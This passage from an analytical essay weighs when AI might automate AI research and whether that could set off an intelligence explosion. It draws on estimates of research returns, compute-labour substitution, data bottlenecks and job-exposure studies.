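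The more useful comparisons are with work that is narrow but hard to check, or broad but easy to check. Designing one clear chart is a small job, but no program can score the result reliably, and Fable 5.1 did it badly. Large software tasks take people months of planning, but Redwood Research expects agents to complete many of them as long as the result is easy to verify. On the freelance projects, a model's success rate was no lower on those that took a professional longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast game.

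These cases support the feedback explanation and count against the breadth explanation, except for music transcription and playtesting. Those two depend on hearing and quick reactions, and a written score is not hard to compare with a recording. AI's failure at them fits Moravec's paradox better than the feedback explanation.

Medicine complicates the feedback view in a different way, because AI has done very well at diagnosis even though feedback in a clinic is slow and patchy. Doctors have published cases with known diagnoses for generations, and a model can learn from those without waiting for a patient to recover. A field with slow feedback may thus be open to early automation if it has good records of how past decisions turned out. Frontier AI companies have such records for small experiments, but only a handful for core training runs.

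AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and office work, depending on the task. A formal proof needs only one check, but an idea that improves a small model by 2 percentage points needs more, because results vary from run to run. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a team needs about eight runs with the change and eight without it before the improvement is as large as the usual 95% margin of error. Sixteen small runs are affordable, and an agent can do them overnight, so this part of AI research is closer to mathematics than to office work, and making training code faster is closer still.

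Deciding what to put in a core training run is at the office end of the scale, or beyond it. A manager can have three colleagues check a doubtful report in an afternoon, but a company may wait months for a single test of a training recipe. Deciding what to measure is no easier, because no number of runs can show whether a team chose the right question. Epoch AI's November test supports this, since models did badly at research design, the part of the test's office work that most resembles AI research.

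The feedback view fits results that people already know, which is easier than predicting them. Economists' record of predicting which jobs machines would take over is also a reason for caution.

### Older attempts to rank jobs

Most predictions of which work AI will automate start from job descriptions. GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* describes the usual method. Researchers take task descriptions from a database such as O*NET and ask AI experts whether a machine could do each task, or write a rubric that sorts tasks by traits such as "physical" and "routine". This requires no new experiments, so one team can cover hundreds of jobs.

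A review by Epoch AI compares the best-known measures of which jobs could be automated. For their 2013 forecast, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could fully automate. They used nine O*NET skill ratings to extend the answers to other jobs, and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues applied similar judgements to tasks instead of whole occupations, and estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk across the OECD's mostly rich countries.

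Later teams tried different evidence:

- Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities each job needs.
- Brynjolfsson and colleagues had online workers rate activities on 23 questions about how well they suit machine learning.
- Webb matched verbs and nouns in AI patents with those in job descriptions.
- Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a system like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes.

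The measures hardly agree. Felten's and Brynjolfsson's are the closest pair among the AI-focused measures that Epoch AI could compare, but one explains only 8% of the variation in the other (a correlation of about 0.28), so a job's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other. The other AI-focused pairs show no correlation. Brynjolfsson's top jobs include concierges and morticians, Felten's include genetic counselors and actuaries, and Webb's include optometrists.

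The measures disagree partly because they measure different things. Halving the time a task takes is a much lower standard than fully automating it, and a patent may describe something no company ever sells. Three of the measures also passed the same modest test. Companies whose jobs scored high on them advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the exposed jobs, though the link was weaker for Brynjolfsson's measure.

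In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues placed mathematicians and accountants among the jobs most exposed to AI. The placement of mathematicians now looks prescient, but nothing in accounting resembles the mathematical proofs of 2026. The study also found that jobs requiring science and critical thinking were less exposed, which doesn't fit well with what has happened in research since. Ranking jobs by exposure separated desk work from manual work fairly well, but it was little help in ordering jobs within desk work, which is what the dispute over AI research is about. Only the surveys of researchers gave dates, and those dates moved by decades.

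### Use in other workplaces

Most workplaces use AI far less than frontier companies do. According to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown.

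OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, each had AI agents running for a total of about three workdays for every day they worked, and AI played a large part in over 90% of research work at Anthropic. These figures are only loosely comparable with those for ordinary firms, because a firm can count as an AI user if one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot, while Anthropic weights its figure by working time. A stricter standard for ordinary firms would widen the gap.

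Cost is unlikely to sustain the gap for long, since the price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling fast. Chip supply may not be an obstacle either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once. It is less certain that employers will want that many.

Adoption has been slow partly because AI's results on real tasks are weak. An office gains little from a report that meets 82% of its requirements if a person has to find and fix the rest, especially when the faults are hard to see. Hong and colleagues expect use to rise sharply as models become good enough at one task after another. This has already happened with basic charts, which their own office now partly automates.

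Work can change sooner when customers can use AI without going through an employer. After Google improved its translation software in 2016 and 2017, the value of freelance translators' online work fell by about 30% in the affected languages compared with other languages, according to Epoch AI's review. Most of the loss was in routine jobs, while adapting texts for new audiences, which calls for judgement, didn't decline. Translators therefore lost routine work to AI years before AI could write a training program.

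## When a feedback loop would start in each case

A company could automate all of its AI research, speed up once, and then slow down. For the feedback loop to keep going, each round of improvements has to add enough research effort to produce the next round, which is harder because researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

### If AI takes over the research early

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* measures this balance with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. Software quality means roughly how much AI work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

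If *r* is 1, each doubling of effort doubles quality, which doubles effort again, so progress continues at the same pace. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of effort less than doubles quality, so progress fades. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles quality, so progress accelerates. It can't accelerate forever, because *r* must drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

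Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three branches of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the three estimates to project how fast training efficiency would grow. Software improvements alone now double it about every 4.5 months. On the averaged figures, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

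The date depends heavily on *r*. The table keeps the other figures and changes only that one.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | Never |
| 1.2 | 87% | About 31 months |
| 1.4 (the average) | 76% | About 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | About 9 months |

This calculation counts time from the point when AI can do all of the research as well as experts, at about today's running costs. OpenAI's chips can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on one research benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of people a frontier company employs. The estimate assumes that OpenAI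 stops serving customers and that an expert-level AI needs no more tokens than the weaker models on the benchmark did.

### What the estimates of *r* rest on

Ho and Whitfill could not observe research effort, so they counted published papers in each branch and compared the growth in papers with the growth in software efficiency. The resulting estimates have wide ranges. For language models, the central estimate is 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the intervals start well below 1, so a feedback loop in those branches could fade.

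Counting the papers in one branch of AI is a poor way to measure the effort behind its progress, because it leaves out work borrowed from other branches. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. Researchers developed these for computer vision, so a count of language papers would miss that work. Including slower-growing academic research would raise *r*, since the same progress would then have come from less growth in effort.

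Another error has the opposite effect. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some ideas, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from such ideas than the historical record suggests.

Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from company data instead of papers. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models about threefold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, those growth rates put *r* just under 1, and the loop would slowly fade. A small change in any of the three rates would move *r* above 1, so this estimate is inconclusive too.

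### Researchers without more chips

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett accept that a software-only feedback loop would be about as likely as not if progress needed only researchers. They think progress also needs data from experiments, which use computing power. Researchers and chips would then be complementary inputs, so more of one would help little without more of the other.

A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters:

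output = (0.5 *L*^*p* + 0.5 *K*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *L* is research labor, *K* is computing power, and output is the pace of software progress, with all three set to 1 today. The value of *p* is 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. An elasticity of 0.7 gives *p* = 1 − 1/0.7 = −0.43.

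If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, *L*^*p* shrinks toward zero because *p* is negative, and the formula approaches 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. Even an infinite number of AI researchers could therefore speed up progress only about fivefold.

| Research labor, with chips fixed | Pace at elasticity 0.7 | Pace at elasticity 0.83 | Pace at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
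| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | Unlimited |

The columns hardly differ in the first row. A company that had just automated its research would see a similar burst of progress in every case, and would learn only later whether its chips were limiting its progress.

The 0.7 is an estimate of how easily labor and capital substitute for each other in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett use it because they know of no good estimate for AI research. The equal weights in the formula are also an assumption. The ceiling would fall from 5 to 2.6 if computing power had a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's company data, and rise to 13 if it had a weight of one-third.

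Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives reasons in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to expect a higher ceiling for AI research than for factories. Manufacturing studies typically look at cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes about twofold, while an automated company might have a thousand times as much labor. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers run small experiments all the time, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn much from building tiny washing machines. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity probably lies between 0.83 and 1.

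That judgement is based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, so it is weak evidence for a precise number. The objection to using factory data is stronger. Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is also weaker now. They pointed out in early 2025 that better programming tools had never dramatically sped up research, but METR has since found that progress at Anthropic is nearly twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the gain to AI.

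Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, or 27 company-years. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. On a simple reading, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that researchers can easily substitute for chips and a shortage of chips puts no ceiling on progress.

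The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

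We can't tell from the data which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but they couldn't check that it did. Forethought offers one argument against the pessimistic version. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress didn't slow down. This makes an elasticity of zero hard to believe, but values such as 0.7 are still quite possible.

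An elasticity of 1 isn't enough for acceleration either. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power counts for two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, the loop gets only a third of the benefit of its growing workforce, which lowers their highest estimate of *r* from 1.9 to about 0.6. Acceleration would require researchers to substitute for chips more easily than that, or experiments to need less computing power as software improves. Forethought expects experiments to need less, since a model that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many tests at the same level of ability. The early case therefore depends heavily on whether small tests still predict how large models behave, which only companies that train large models can check properly.

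### Whether the gains reach other work

Many forecasts assume that if the feedback loop runs and AI becomes extremely good at AI research, it will master everything else within a year or so.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts this. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that for most kinds of work nobody has recorded the work itself. The internet contains a great deal of code, which is the work of programming, but it contains mostly descriptions and advice about running a company or negotiating a treaty. Claude can write sensible strategy tips for the board game Dominion but still play it badly.

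Reed thinks simulations wouldn't fill the gap, because the AI building them would have to know how real customers and voters behave. Some of that information doesn't exist until someone offers a product or runs for office. An isolated AI could raise its scores on many tests without getting better at the work they are supposed to represent.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) responds that people who argue as Reed does confuse a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, produced networks that mastered each game. An AI that was superhuman at AI research could invent a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. An AI trained with that method would still have to learn each job, but it would need only a few months'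 worth of examples instead of millions of them.

Two of Forethought's examples support less than they seem to. AlphaZero played games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and could play as many practice games as it needed, conditions that Reed says most jobs lack. The transformer carried over from text to images and sound, but it needed huge amounts of data in each new field, so it shows that a learning method can transfer but not that it can be data-efficient. Human learning is the better example, because evolution shaped it long before anyone practiced accounting or physics, and people can learn either from a few years of study. So a data-efficient general method is possible, though nobody knows how hard it is to find.

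Reed also replies that researchers can't judge which learning method is best without a wide range of real problems to try it on. Forethought proposes developing methods on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and testing them on very different ones, such as specialized accounting software or a government computer system. This test doesn't require an intelligence explosion. If new training methods repeatedly carried over to unfamiliar software with few examples, Reed's position would be much harder to defend.

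Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion. This is optimistic. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from, but the recordings wouldn't contain a full tax year or the outcome of a two-year construction project. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data, and expects AI companies to offer exclusive deals or very high prices to get it.

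Reed's argument is more convincing about the order of events than about the outcome. Nobody can learn a company's unwritten rules from a data center, so AI would have to enter workplaces before it could take over the jobs there. New employees also have to learn those rules on the job, and they usually manage within months. Reed concludes that the abilities would come from slow, expensive deployment across the economy, but deployment would be neither slow nor expensive if AI learned as fast as a good trainee and one copy could pass on what it learned to the others.

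*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Its condition for a self-sustaining feedback loop includes only the narrow ones. AI progress could therefore accelerate inside a few companies while output elsewhere changes little, except in work that resembles AI research, such as software and mathematics.

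### If ordinary work goes first

Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite sequence, because they think an AI that could do everything a researcher does could already do most other jobs. They expect companies to keep building larger data centers and each generation of AI to take over a few more kinds of work. Workers would lose jobs in several disruptive waves over years or decades. Economic growth would rise as AI labor became abundant, and explosive progress in science and technology would come only afterward.

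A "general automation explosion" also has a feedback loop, but it runs through the whole economy. AI produces more goods and income, people invest some of the income in chips and machines, and those produce still more. This loop doesn't require AI to do any AI research. A small version already exists inside AI companies, which use revenue and investors' money to buy more chips for the next model.

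In this scenario, AI would already do most office work by the time it could do all of AI research, so the software loop would have less left to change and couldn't be what first made AI transformative. The loop could still make AI workers cheaper to run and better than the best people in each field. It would do less for physical jobs, which are limited partly by how many robots factories can build.

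But the late loop might run further than an early one because it would have more chips. In the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as many researchers raise the pace 2.4-fold if the number of chips stays the same, and tenfold if it also grows tenfold. AI that already worked throughout the semiconductor industry could help supply those chips, so Erdil and Barnett's main objection to an early explosion is much weaker against a late one, although new factories would still take time to build.

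The public would also have much more warning if AI research were automated late. Erdil and Barnett expect that mass job losses would change opinions about AI long before it had its largest effects. By the time the feedback loop started, governments would have years of experience in regulating AI and supporting displaced workers, whereas they might have little if AI research were automated early.

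Public anger could also disrupt the scenario, which relies on ever more data centers. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-center projects in the first three months of 2026, before any widespread job losses. If AI put millions of people out of work, opposition would presumably be much stronger, and both the economic loop and the software loop would have fewer chips.

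### If AI takes over the research bit by bit

Neither sequence quite fits late 2026, when AI does much of the work in AI research under human direction. This partial automation can already speed up research, so the feedback loop may have no clear starting date.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the partial loop is, measuring AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used in its study of Anthropic. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself, with no extra people or chips, if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

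Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

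However, the 15% threshold assumes that *r* is 1. If *r* were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain would just pass it. A twofold gain would pass only if *r* were about 3.5, which is above the 90% interval for language models. So whether the loop already sustains itself depends on *r* and the size of the gain, and nobody knows either well. The gain per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which it probably wouldn't have allowed if the agents weren't useful.

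Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that the loop could take off even if AI research is never fully automated. The share of tasks AI does and the work it gets out of each chip would both have to grow fast enough at the same time. If AI stopped taking over tasks, the remaining human work would limit the pace, as in the speed-up formula for a single project. If it got no more work out of each chip, the company would only be spreading the same AI labor over more tasks.

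Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each condition and, as with *r*, the loop accelerates only if both exceed 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

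Tadepalli may overestimate how quickly AI will take over research tasks. The estimate is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI can do every research task below a certain length, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. But the decisions that researchers have kept are quick to make and hard to check, so a longer time horizon on checkable tasks may do little to automate them. The model also leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments and training, the basis of Erdil and Barnett's objection.

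Progress could also come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose running a model takes two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that step a thousand times more efficient, the whole process becomes just under twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains from AI where results are easy to verify, such as in making models cheaper to run, than in designing new model architectures.

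An outsider who saw a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion, or mistake the pause afterward for proof that no explosion was coming. Better measurements would help tell them apart. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Frontier companies could ask their managers this now, and the answers would show whether those managers expect chips to limit the loop.
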